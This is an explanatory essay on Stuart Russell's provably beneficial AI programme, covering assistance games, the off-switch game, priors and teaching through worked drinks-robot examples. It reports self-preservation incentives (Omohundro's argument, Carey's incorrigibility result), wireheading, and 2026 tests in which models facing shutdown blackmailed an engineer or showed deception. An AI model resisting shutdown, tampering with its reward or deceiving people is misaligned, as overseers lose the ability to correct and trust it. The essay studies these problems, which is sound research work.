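# Provably beneficial AI: what a proof of benefit to humans would require and why it is hard

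## What is provably beneficial AI, and where did the idea come from?

Provably beneficial AI is a research programme that aims to design systems for which a mathematical theorem shows, under stated assumptions, that people are better off with the system than without it. The main figure behind it is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author with Peter Norvig of the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Russell wants a guarantee that would hold however capable the machine becomes, even if it becomes more capable than the people it serves.

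Russell's essay *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines a machine as beneficial if a person's expected reward is higher when the machine is available, whatever that person's reward function is. "Expected" and "reward" are technical terms here, and most of the later disputes are about them.

### The basic concepts

In AI, an agent is something that perceives its surroundings and acts in them. A household robot that makes drinks for one person, Anna, is an agent. Under this broad definition, Anna and a thermostat are agents too.

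A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. If Anna likes coffee, a morning with coffee might score 10 and a morning with tea 4. A reward function breaks a utility function into steps and scores each state or action as it occurs. The rewards might be minus 1 for every minute Anna waits, plus 10 when a hot cup arrives, and minus 50 if the robot scalds her. A task is usually shorter to write down as rewards. In Russell's example, backgammon, the reward is zero until the game ends and then a number between –192 and +192, while the utility of a position halfway through depends on every roll of the dice still to come. Adding up rewards assumes what economists call stationary preferences, which roughly means that Anna's ranking of two futures does not depend on when they start.

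The robot does not know which drink Anna prefers, so its designers give it a prior, the probabilities it assigns to her possible preferences before it has any evidence. Suppose the prior includes two possible preferences, each with probability one half.

| | Utility of coffee | Utility of tea |
|---|---|---|
| Anna is a coffee drinker | 10 | 4 |
| Anna is a tea drinker | 0 | 8 |

The expected value of an action is the average of its utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For coffee that is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, and for tea ½ × 4 + ½ × 8 = 6. The robot should make tea, because wrongly making tea loses less utility than wrongly making coffee.

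Then one morning Anna makes herself coffee. Suppose a coffee drinker would do this on 90% of mornings and a tea drinker on 20%. The robot multiplies the prior probability of each type of drinker by the chance that such a person would make coffee (0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10), then rescales the results to sum to one. The probability that Anna is a coffee drinker rises to about 0.82. Coffee now has an expected value of about 8.2 and tea about 4.7, so the robot switches to coffee.

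The robot has just done a small piece of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a machine receives rewards and learns how to behave. The 90% and 20% figures make up the robot's human model, which is the assumed rule for how a person's preferences produce their behaviour. If the designers had picked other figures, the robot would have drawn a different conclusion from the same cup of coffee.

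### The standard model

The usual way to build such a robot is simpler. Someone writes down an objective, and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. Russell calls this the standard model. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he traces its idea of intelligence to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. The model also extends well beyond AI. Control engineers minimise cost functions, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise utility or profit. The model works very well for chess, because the rules define winning and nothing outside the board matters.

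Russell argues that outside such places people almost never manage to state their objectives completely and correctly. If Anna's robot is told to serve as many coffees as possible before eight o'clock, its best plan may be to start at four in the morning and make forty cups. Russell often uses the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, got exactly that, and lost his food, drink and family as a result. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the same worry about machines in 1960, when he wrote that people who use a machine had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

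Wiener limited this warning to machines whose operation people cannot effectively interfere with. Anna can unplug a clumsy robot and rewrite its instructions, but a more capable one may prevent her from doing so. Russell draws here on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who observed in 2008 that an agent with almost any objective has a reason to keep itself running, because it cannot achieve the objective otherwise. A robot needs no survival instinct to have this reason, since it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. So the better the machine is at its job, the harder it is for people to correct a badly stated objective.

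Russell cites the algorithms that choose what people see on social media as a case that already exists. Their objective is typically to maximize clicks, and he argues that they learn to change users into people whose clicks are easier to predict. The example is plausible, but the source he cites for it is a magazine article he co-wrote.

Some critics think this picture is confused. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, writing in the *New York Times* in 2019, doubted that a machine could have general intelligence yet lack the common sense and social judgement that would stop it from doing something absurd. Russell had already responded to a similar objection, that smarter machines will have better goals because smarter people do. He found little evidence that smarter people have better goals, and no reason to infer from this that smarter machines would. Mitchell's objection is stronger,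 since understanding people surely is part of general intelligence. But in the standard model, a robot could understand that Anna did not mean forty cups and still maximise the same number.

### Three principles

Russell proposes instead that the objective stay with people and that the machine have to learn what it is. He stated this idea as three principles, first in the 2017 essay and then in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which has the version most people quote.

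| | 2017 wording | 2019 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | "The machine's purpose is to maximize the realization of human values." | "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." |
| Uncertainty | "The machine is initially uncertain about what those human values are." | "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." |
| Evidence | "Machines can learn about human values by observing the choices that we humans make." | "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour." |

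The obvious change between Russell's 2017 and 2019 principles is from "values" to "preferences". "Values" suggests a moral code, perhaps one that the machine itself holds. "Preferences" in the 2019 sense covers everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future, so a dislike of skimmed milk counts along with hopes for one's grandchildren. In 2017 Russell also stated that the machine has no purpose of its own and no innate desire to protect itself; in 2019 he conveyed this with the word "only". He also strengthened the principle about evidence, from saying that machines *can* learn from human choices to saying that human behaviour is the ultimate source of what they know about preferences. On this reading, a programmer's list of good values is itself human behaviour, which the machine should treat as evidence. Russell meant all three principles as guidance for the people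 who design machines, not as rules to write into the code.

The principles rule out two shortcuts. The first is to have the robot run IRL on Anna and adopt her reward function as its own. The robot would then try to get coffee for itself, when its objective has to be that Anna gets what she wants. The second is to have Anna score each cup out of ten and tell the robot to maximise the score. The robot might do best by manipulating Anna into always awarding a ten, which researchers call wireheading. Russell avoids this by treating the score as evidence about her preferences and never as the reward itself, so a robot that tampers with the score gains nothing and loses information.

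### Why uncertainty needs evidence

Uncertainty alone does not make a machine cautious. Before Anna made her coffee, the robot expected her to value tea at 6 and coffee at 5. If it were never going to learn anything more about her, it would make tea. A second robot, built on the standard model and certain that those values are exactly right, would also make tea. The two robots would act the same way in every situation of this kind.

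The reason is a line of algebra. Write θ for one possible set of preferences, P(θ) for its probability, and U(a, θ) for the utility of action a if θ is true. The uncertain robot picks the action with the highest average

Ū(a) = Σ P(θ) U(a, θ), summed over every θ.

If P(θ) never changes, then Ū is a fixed objective like any other, and the machine may simply optimise it.

Now let the robot ask. Suppose that the question irritates Anna by 1 point and that she answers truthfully. Half the time she turns out to be a coffee drinker and gets 10; half the time she gets tea worth 8. The average is 9, or 8 after the irritation, which beats the 6 from making tea straight away. The robot with the fixed objective would never ask, since no answer could change its ranking and the question costs a point. In general, for any free piece of evidence e,

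Σ P(e) · max over a of [Σ P(θ | e) U(a, θ)] ≥ max over a of [Σ P(θ) U(a, θ)].

The left side is the robot's expected value if it sees the evidence before choosing, and the right side is its expected value if it chooses immediately. The two are equal when no evidence could lead it to a better choice. But both sides use the robot's own probabilities, so if its prior or its model of the human is bad, it can predict a gain that Anna never receives.

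Russell sees the main difference between the standard model and his own as the machine's continuing to receive information about human preferences while it runs. This can give the machine a reason to let a person switch it off, because the person's attempt to do so is also evidence about their preferences. But once the machine has learned all it expects to learn, it is back to optimising a fixed average over the preferences it thinks people might have, including any errors in that average.

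AI researchers were slow to take any of this up. They accepted in the 1980s that a machine cannot be certain of the state of the world or the effects of its actions, but they mostly went on treating the objective as known. Russell finds this odd because many of them worked on problems such as recommending medical treatments, where the wishes of the patient, family, hospital and insurer differ from case to case and are not known in advance. He suspects that the averaging result is part of the explanation, because uncertainty about the reward makes no difference in the standard textbook problems.

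### From IRL to *Human Compatible*

The programme's technical starting point is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Russell proposed in a 1998 conference paper. He and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. IRL was originally attractive because, if a reward function is a concise way to state a task, it is also a concise way to explain what somebody is doing.

The question of benefit became prominent in 2015, when *AI Magazine* published *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. The paper drew on a conference about the future of AI and became the basis of an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. It distinguished verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). Its example was a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can follow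 that instruction by repeatedly emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. A proof that the software follows its specification (the mathematical statement of which behaviour is acceptable) would be correct, but it would not show that the robot leaves the floor clean. No further proof could have caught the mistake, because "beneficial" had no formal definition against which to check the specification.

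Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. He and three colleagues, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, turned the principles into a mathematical problem called the assistance game, in which a human and a machine share a payoff that only the human knows. The 2017 essay then supplied the definition of benefit that had been missing two years earlier. It defined benefit as higher expected reward for the human, which makes it something a theorem can prove. This mostly moves the difficulty to two assumptions, that a reward function captures what is good for Anna and that the human model describes her.

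Russell claimed results "at least in simple cases", under assumptions that he called reasonable "if not strictly true". He hoped the approach would work in practice because there are vast written and filmed records of what people do and how others react, and because companies have a strong commercial motive to get preferences right. One domestic robot that cooks the family cat because it fails to account for the cat's sentimental value would finish the industry. He also listed obstacles, including that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, that they disagree with one another, and that some of them are evil. *Human Compatible* presented the argument to general readers in 2019 but did not resolve these problems.

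### Russell's position in 2026

The technology has changed since the argument was first made. At a summit in India in November 2026, Russell dated the change to about 2020, when the field stopped trying to build rational agents and "started just imitating human beings", as Hindustan Times reported in *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*. The people who wrote the training text want to stay alive, get rich and gain power, and he expects machines that imitate them to acquire the same objectives. Such a machine would violate the principle that its only objective is to satisfy human preferences, even though nobody had given it a bad objective. As evidence he cited tests in which models that faced a shutdown blackmailed the engineer responsible. The tests are evidence of the behaviour, but Russell is inferring that imitation caused it. He does not think developers can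 fix this afterwards. He told an audience in New Delhi in February that adding safety to a finished system "just absolutely doesn't work", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026).

In October Russell appeared to go further. OpenAI had just scrapped a model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed deception and other misalignment, and he commented, "I think it's about time". The Information ran the interview under the headline *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he called perfect alignment an unattainable goal and regretted having introduced the term in 2014. This is close to a restatement of the programme, though it sounds like a retreat from it. He rejects a machine that knows exactly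 what people want, which is the kind of machine the principle of uncertainty was meant to replace.

He said much the same in November to the Estonian broadcaster ERR. In ERR's *TI pioneer*, he admits that the first edition of his textbook, in 1994, overlooked the problem with the standard model, which is that no single performance measure can capture everything that matters. He still proposes a machine that stays uncertain of its goals. According to Daily Baltic's summary, *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he now adds that a machine short of information should put humanity's interests ahead of the individual user's, whereas Anna's robot had only Anna's interests to serve.

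It is less clear how soon Russell thinks all this will matter. In February, in Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, he said artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas) was several major breakthroughs away. By November he was putting it one to four years away, according to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*. But Hindustan Times, covering the same conversation, attributes the range of 2027 to 2030 to the heads of AI companies and quotes Russell as adding that he, an outsider, did not know where the leading edge was, so he may not have changed his own estimate.

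He is clearer on policy. In September, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he argued that slowing down is the wrong goal, because driving at a cliff at 40 miles an hour is little better than driving at it at 60. He wants a barrier that developers can pass only after demonstrating that their system has the necessary safety properties, as with aeroplanes and medicines, and he wants "cast-iron guarantees" that nobody can build a system that escapes human control. He does not claim to know how to meet this very high standard. He has long asked others how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves, and in November, in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, he said that a positive answer seemed "extraordinarily difficult" to find. InternetUA reports him as saying that even the more basic step of turning the wish that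 AI should benefit people into an exact mathematical objective is extremely hard.

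## What would a theorem of benefit have to say?

In his 2017 slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell stated the theorem he wanted as "The human is provably better off with the robot." He proposed that researchers define a formal problem, F, and assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well. They would then prove that a person with such a robot is better off, and gradually make F more like the real world.

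This plan could cover machines far more capable than any we have, because the proof would concern the solution to F, not the algorithm that finds it. Similarly, a mathematician can prove that perfect play wins a certain chess endgame without knowing who is playing. But no machine solves hard problems perfectly, and the proof would not apply to a robot that solves F only partly, since it may behave very differently from one that solves F completely.

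### The template in *Human Compatible*

Two years later, on pages 185–190 of *Human Compatible*, Russell sketched a theorem that allows for imperfect machines. Its premises describe the machine's components, their connections to each other and to the environment, the learning algorithm each one runs, and the internal feedback that algorithm optimises, plus "a few more conditions". The conclusion is that, with very high probability, the machine's behaviour will be very nearly as valuable to humans as the best that any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could achieve. Russell wants this to hold however smart the components become.

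He says nobody should try to prove that a machine behaves optimally, or even nearly so, because that is almost certainly computationally impossible. He explains that the template includes the hedges "very high probability" and "very close" because they are typically the best one can do with machines that learn. He adds that we are a long way from proving any such theorem for really intelligent machines in the real world.

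The comparison with equally well-equipped machines goes back to Russell's earlier work on bounded optimality, which asks for the best program that a given machine can run. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* includes a relaxed version, in which a program passes if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well as any other program on the original machine. The comparison can use each program's worst-case performance across all environments or its average over a probability distribution of environments. A theorem of benefit involves the same choice between worst case and average, but across people instead of environments.

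### Eight things to fill in

Anyone who wants to prove such a theorem has to settle eight things. The table compares Russell's template with a much smaller model, the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In that game the robot is considering one action. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

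| | Template in *Human Compatible* | Off-switch game |
|---|---|---|
| Class of machines | Stated components and learning algorithms | Any robot that maximises expected utility exactly |
| Environment | Connected to the machine in a stated way | A single decision |
| Human model | Left open | The human allows the action unless it would harm her |
| Measure of benefit | Value for humans | The human's utility |
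| Benchmark | The best machine with the same resources | The robot switched off, which counts as 0 |
| Tolerance | "Very close" | None needed |
| Probability | "Very high" | None needed |
| Growing capability | The result must survive it | The robot already reasons perfectly |

The off-switch game specifies nearly every row of the table, but only because it leaves out almost everything about the world. The template can include the world, but it leaves most rows vague. No choice in the table can establish whether the premises would be true of a real machine.

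The benchmark makes a large difference. If the theorem only promises that people are no worse off than with no machine, a robot that never moves satisfies it. Russell's template asks for much more, but it doesn't quite imply the one-line theorem from 2017. Suppose a machine comes within ε of the best behaviour its hardware allows, and suppose that doing nothing is one of the things the hardware can do. Then

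V(machine) ≥ V(best) − ε ≥ V(nothing) − ε,

where V is the value to the person. She could still end up worse off by as much as ε. Even "no machine" needs care. If Anna threw out her kettle when the robot arrived, switching the robot off leaves her worse off than if she had never owned it.

The probability is also ambiguous, since it could cover bad luck in the machine's training data, random events in the world, or differences between people. If it covers differences between people, a guarantee that the machine helps with probability 0.9 can be true even if the machine harms one in ten users.

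### Benefit on average and benefit for each person

Suppose a company sells robots that serve drinks to many households. Each buyer wants either tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 1 to the buyer, the wrong one −2 and no drink 0. The robot assigns a 90% probability to each buyer wanting tea. It can also ask, and the buyer will always answer truthfully, but being asked irritates them and lowers their payoff.

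| | Tea drinker | Coffee drinker | Average if 90% want tea | Average if 50% want tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve tea unasked | 1 | −2 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Ask, at a cost of 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ask, at a cost of 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Serve nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot chooses using the 90% column because that matches its belief. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.1, the robot asks, because 0.9 is more than 0.7. Every buyer then gets 0.9, so each is better off with the robot than without it.

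If asking lowers the value by 0.4, the robot expects 0.6 from asking and 0.7 from serving tea unasked, so it serves tea. Buyers are still better off on average, so a theorem about the average would still be true. But a coffee drinker gets −2 and would have been better off without the robot, even though the robot had the right probabilities and maximised the right quantity.

The switch happens when the penalty for asking is 0.3 points, because the answer has a one in ten chance of changing what the robot serves, and a change gains 3 points, the difference between the right drink and the wrong one.

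Now suppose the robot still believes that 90% of buyers want tea, but only half do. Serving tea unasked is then worth −0.5 on average, so the company would do less harm by selling nothing. The robot still calculates an expected benefit of 0.7. "Expected benefit" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify whose probabilities it uses.

The company could protect every buyer by making the robot ask whenever asking reduces the buyer's payoff by less than 1. If asking reduces it by 0.4, everyone gets 0.6 and nobody gets −2. But if 90% of buyers want tea, this protection lowers the average payoff by 0.1. The company can calculate that loss, but the calculation doesn't settle whether to accept it. Most people would probably accept an occasional wrong drink for a better average, but they would be much less willing to accept mistakes if the robot were handing out medicines.

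An average benefit is easiest to defend when there are many buyers, because their gains and losses can be counted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that, at the extreme, the two players in their game could represent the human race and all AI systems together. There is only one human race, so we can't check the prior against a sample. A favourable average over all the preferences humanity might have had would be of little use if the system made us worse off under the preferences we actually have.

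### The claim of benefit for everyone

In his 2017 essay, Russell makes the stronger kind of claim. He writes that in some cases a robot provably meets the essay's definition of benefit, a higher expected reward "regardless of what the human's actual reward function is", and he credits the result to the off-switch paper. By 2019, a later version of *Provably Beneficial AI* had "Theorem: robot is provably beneficial" next to a diagram of the off-switch game.

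The first theorem in the off-switch paper is about the robot's incentive. If the human is rational, the robot never expects to do worse by waiting for the human's decision than by acting or switching itself off. If the robot also gives some probability to the action helping and some to it harming, it strictly prefers to wait. Both results are relative to the robot's own beliefs.

Russell's claim follows after one more step. Let U be the action's true value to the human. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when U is positive, which gives her U, and presses the switch when U is negative, which gives her 0. She therefore never gets less than 0, whatever her preferences. Strictly, "higher" should be "no lower", because a human who presses the switch gains nothing from having the robot.

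The step depends on the robot waiting. If the robot is certain the action will help, waiting and acting look equally good to it, so it may act without waiting. If U is really −5, the human then gets −5. So even the claim about every possible person needs an assumption about what the robot believes.

The off-switch game also assumes that the robot loses nothing by waiting, so a robot with only one chance in a million of being wrong will still wait. If waiting has a downside, the robot weighs that downside against the harm it expects to avoid, as the drinks robot does. It then waits only if its doubt is large enough, and a robot that is too confident will go ahead.

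No useful robot could literally benefit people regardless of their reward functions, because for anything a robot changes, one can write down a reward function that counts the change as a loss. For example, a buyer may find questions so irritating that each one lowers their utility by 1.5, which leaves them at −0.5 even when the right drink arrives. The off-switch game avoids this problem because the human's utility is the same whether or not the robot has stopped to announce its plan. In a richer setting, the theorem would have to specify which preferences it covers.

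### Support and bias

Russell (2022) later put the claim more cautiously, writing in *If We Succeed* that a robot solving an assistance game has "nonnegative value to humans" under certain assumptions about the "support and bias" of its prior. Nearly the same sentence appears in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Russell doesn't spell out the assumptions in either text, but the drinks robot example shows why both would be needed.

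The support of a prior is the set of possibilities to which it gives more than zero probability. Suppose the company's engineers forget to include coffee in the robot's prior, so the robot gives it a probability of zero. No evidence can raise that probability, because zero times anything is zero. If a buyer shouts "coffee", the robot must explain the noise some other way. It serves tea, and the buyer gets −2 every morning.

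*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that similar mistakes, in this case errors in the reward functions that programmers write down, can also remove a robot's incentive to follow a shutdown command. Carey would prefer guarantees that depend on less, such as the correctness of one small verified module. To rely on the prior, programmers have to include every relevant possibility in it, and they may not notice one that is missing.

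Bias here means a systematic gap between the robot's probabilities and the true ones. The robot that believed 90% when the truth was 50% gave coffee some probability in its prior and still did harm on average. A biased robot can still be worth having, as long as its average benefit stays above zero. If it serves tea unasked, each additional percentage point of coffee drinkers lowers that average by 0.03, so it falls from 0.7 to zero when a third of buyers want coffee.

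Given enough time, evidence often corrects a biased prior, but the robot may act before it does. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) analyse a task in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. The person wants one of two shapes, and the robot doesn't know which. At the decisive moment, the shape the person wants requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows a block either at the side or on top.

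The robot assumes that the person simply builds efficiently, so it expects a side block for certain if the person wants the first shape, and half the time if the person wants the second. Seeing a side block therefore only doubles the odds of the first shape. If the first shape is the right one but the robot started out 30% confident in it, the robot ends up about 46% confident and finishes the wrong shape. Placing a block on top makes things worse, since that only fits the wrong shape. If the robot starts with more than two-thirds confidence in the wrong shape, nothing the person does can stop it in time, even though its prior included the truth and the person acted perfectly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games the robot can avoid this trap by treating the person's moves as deliberate signals.

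### What the assistance-game paper proves

Russell credits the later claim to *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a second paper by the same Berkeley group. None of the three theorems in its main text compares having a robot with not having one. The first shows that finding the best joint behaviour for human and robot reduces to a planning problem with a single decision-maker. The second is the averaging result described earlier, which applies to a robot that can learn nothing more. The third shows that doing a task as well as possible is sometimes not the best way for a person to teach the robot.

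The paper does, however, define what it means for human and robot to play well, and a result about benefit follows quickly from that definition. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected reward, averaged over the prior. Suppose that the robot can do nothing at all, and that an idle robot leaves the person exactly where she would have been without it. Then one available pair of strategies is for the person to live as she would have anyway while the robot sits idle. The best pair can't score lower than that one. In the earlier notation, with P for the prior:

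Average over P of V(best pair, θ) ≥ average over P of V(idle robot, θ).

This shows that the robot has nonnegative value on average, but the robot can still leave some people worse off, such as the coffee drinker who gets −2. The inequality is also proved only for averages over P. That isn't a problem in the paper's model, where the human's preferences come from the same prior that the robot uses and the prior is therefore unbiased by definition, but a real designer has to estimate the prior.

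The human also has to play her half of the best pair of policies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that in practice nobody can program both players to follow a coordinated plan, although working out the plan may help to train people as teachers. If the person doesn't behave as the robot expects, the inequality no longer applies, even if the prior is exactly right.

Both claims are defensible. The 2017 claim covers every possible person, but only in a very small game where waiting has no downside. The later claim covers a much wider class of games, but the short argument for it shows a benefit only on average.

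### Can designers avoid relying on the prior?

Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies gives it a stronger incentive to check before acting but makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this for a designer who knows how preferences vary among customers and whose robot gets a noisy reading of what each customer wants. The robot's average value peaked when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from excess uncertainty was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

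This is a real loss, though part of it comes from the choice of measure. A drinks robot that believed buyers were evenly split between tea and coffee would ask even if asking reduced the payoff by 0.4. If 90% of buyers want tea, asking lowers the average payoff from 0.7 to 0.6. It also prevents any coffee drinker from getting −2, but averaging gives no extra weight to avoiding that outcome.

A robot could also try to increase a person's empowerment, roughly the influence her actions have on what happens next, without inferring her preferences. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) contains a theorem that links empowerment to a lower bound on the person's expected reward, when she cares enough about the distant future. The robot can act without a prior over her reward functions, but the proof that it helps still relies on one. In its simplest form, the proof assumes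 that her possible reward functions are spread uniformly around zero. For other distributions, it may need a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want.

Greater capability makes errors in the prior more harmful. Suppose the company's next robot gives out medicines, where the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one −20. If the robot is 90% sure which is right, it estimates that acting unasked is worth −1.1, so it asks, even if asking subtracts 0.4. Russell hopes for this behaviour, in which higher stakes make the machine more careful. But a more capable robot will usually be more confident. At 99.9%, it estimates that acting unasked is worth 0.979 and stops asking, even if a question subtracts only 0.1. If it is wrong about its customers and only half of them need the medicine it gives, the average result is −9.5, compared with −0.5 for the drinks robot.

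## What has been proved about machines that help a person whose preferences they do not know?

Most of the results are about the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The game's formal definition has eight parts.

| Ingredient | Symbol | With Anna and her robot |
|---|---|---|
| World states | S | What is in the kitchen and where |
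| Human's actions | A_H | Fill the kettle, point at a jar, wait |
| Robot's actions | A_R | Make coffee, make tea, wait |
| Transition rule | T | The chance of each next state, given the current state and both actions |
| Preference parameter | θ, from a set Θ | Whether Anna is a coffee or a tea drinker |
| Shared reward | R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | How good this step is for Anna |
| Prior | P₀ | The chance of each starting state and each θ |
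| Discount | γ, from 0 to 1 | How much less a reward counts for each step of delay |

A random draw from the prior fixes the starting state and θ. Anna sees θ and the robot doesn't. At each step they both see the state, both choose an action and both receive the same reward, and the transition rule then produces the next state. A policy is a rule that gives a player's action for every history that player might have seen. The value of a pair of policies is the expected discounted total,

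V = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The optimal pair is the one with the highest V. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as the best that human and robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned her own preferences.

Even without an instruction in the definition to teach or learn, Anna has a reason to teach because the robot's later actions affect her reward, and the robot has a reason to learn because its reward depends on θ. Ordinary IRL leaves this out because it assumes the person behaves as if no robot were watching.

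In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell writes that a robot uncertain about θ will also generally prefer "minimally invasive" behaviour, because it doesn't know which features of the world the person cares about. If Anna keeps a cracked vase on the worktop, the robot should work around it.

### From two players to one planner

Cooperative games in which each player has private information are extremely hard to solve. General methods take time that is doubly exponential (an exponential of an exponential) in the size of the game. The assistance game is easier because θ is its only private information.

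Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace the two players with one, an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that Anna and the robot both see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives Anna a small rulebook, such as "if you are a coffee drinker, fill the kettle; if you are a tea drinker, point at the tea". Anna follows the rule for her own type, and the coordinator learns something about θ from what she does. The coordinator's planning problem has a partly hidden state, which makes it a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and researchers already have methods for those. It has only as many states as the number of world states times the number of possible preferences.

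The robot can therefore play its part perfectly while tracking only the current state and its probabilities for θ, without recording how it arrived at those probabilities.

The remaining difficulty is the number of rulebooks. If Anna has three actions and two possible preferences, there are 3² = 9 rulebooks at every step. With twenty possible preferences, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) shows how to remove this exponential factor without losing the optimal solution, by using the fact that the human has full information. The method also doesn't require the human to be perfectly rational. In the larger games it could solve, the human taught, the robot interpreted her behaviour as teaching, and she got more value as a result.

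### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove with a small example that doing a task well can be a poor way to teach it. Russell also uses the example in *Human Compatible*.

Anna and the robot are making office supplies. A clip is worth p to her and a staple 1 − p, and the robot considers every p between 0 and 1 equally likely. Anna goes first and can make 2 clips, 1 of each, or 2 staples. The robot watches, then makes 90 clips, 50 of each, or 90 staples, and the game ends.

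Suppose Anna acts as she would if she were alone. Two clips are worth 2p to her, one of each is worth p + (1 − p) = 1, and two staples are worth 2(1 − p). She makes two clips whenever p is above 0.5 and two staples whenever it is below, so she makes one of each only if she values them equally. A robot that expects this takes two clips to mean that p is between 0.5 and 1. At the average of that range, 0.75, 90 clips are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 clips. For the same reason, it makes 90 staples if she makes two staples. If she made one of each, the robot would conclude that p is 0.5 and make 50 of each, because that would be worth 50 and 90 of either would be worth 45.

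Now let Anna take these replies into account.

| Anna makes | Robot replies with | Total value to Anna |
|---|---|---|
| 2 clips | 90 clips | 92p |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − p) |

Making one of each beats making two clips when 51 > 92p, which means p is below 51/92, or about 0.554. It beats making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − p), which means p is above 41/92, or about 0.446. Between those thresholds, Anna should make one of each, even though it is not the best use of her own turn.

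At p = 0.52, making two clips leads to a total value of 92 × 0.52 = 47.84, and making one of each leads to 51. If Anna makes one of each, she loses 0.04 on her own turn, because her items are worth 1 and two clips would have been worth 1.04. She gains 3.2 on the robot's turn, because the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 clips, worth 46.8.

The robot has no reason to change its replies when it realises that Anna is teaching. One of each now means that p is between 0.446 and 0.554, where the average is still 0.5, and two clips now mean that p is above 0.554. So Anna can start teaching without warning, and the robot will still do the right thing. In some other games, such as the block-building task that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac analysed, the robot has to know that the person's moves are signals.

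The example proves that teaching can beat expert performance, but the gain is small. These are the average totals if every p is equally likely:

| | Average value to Anna |
|---|---|
| No robot | 1.50 |
| Robot ignores what Anna makes | 51.50 |
| Anna acts as if alone, robot learns from it | 69.00 |
| Anna teaches | 69.27 |
| Robot knows p from the start | 69.28 |

Nearly all the benefit of learning comes from the robot simply watching Anna. Teaching adds 0.27, and she would act differently to teach the robot for only about 11% of possible values of p. Teaching still closes almost the entire remaining gap to a robot that knows her preferences perfectly, and that gap can be wider in games with more to communicate.

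### A simulated test of teaching

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a larger game, where a robot moves around a grid. Each square has a reward that depends on its distance from certain landmarks. The robot knows where the landmarks are but not how much the human likes or dislikes each one. In the first half of the game, the human steers while the robot watches. The robot then starts again from a random square and steers itself, using a standard IRL method to estimate the rewards.

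The human was simulated and came in two versions. The expert steered so as to collect the most reward. The teacher chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) records how much time the path spends near each landmark, and φ_θ is the average record the robot would expect from someone with preferences θ. The first term is the reward collected along the path. The second is a penalty for giving the robot a misleading record, and η sets its weight.

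The experiment tested both versions of the human with 3 landmark features and with 10, using a random sample of 500 sets of preferences for each combination. The main measure was regret, the value the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true rewards. The teacher did better on regret and on two measures of the accuracy of the robot's estimate (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for all three). These statistics show that the difference was consistent, but not how much it would matter to a user. On the two accuracy measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, which the researchers attribute to 3 features being easier to teach.

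In one of their examples, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that area was and little else. The teacher visited both good areas, which improved the robot's estimate of the whole map.

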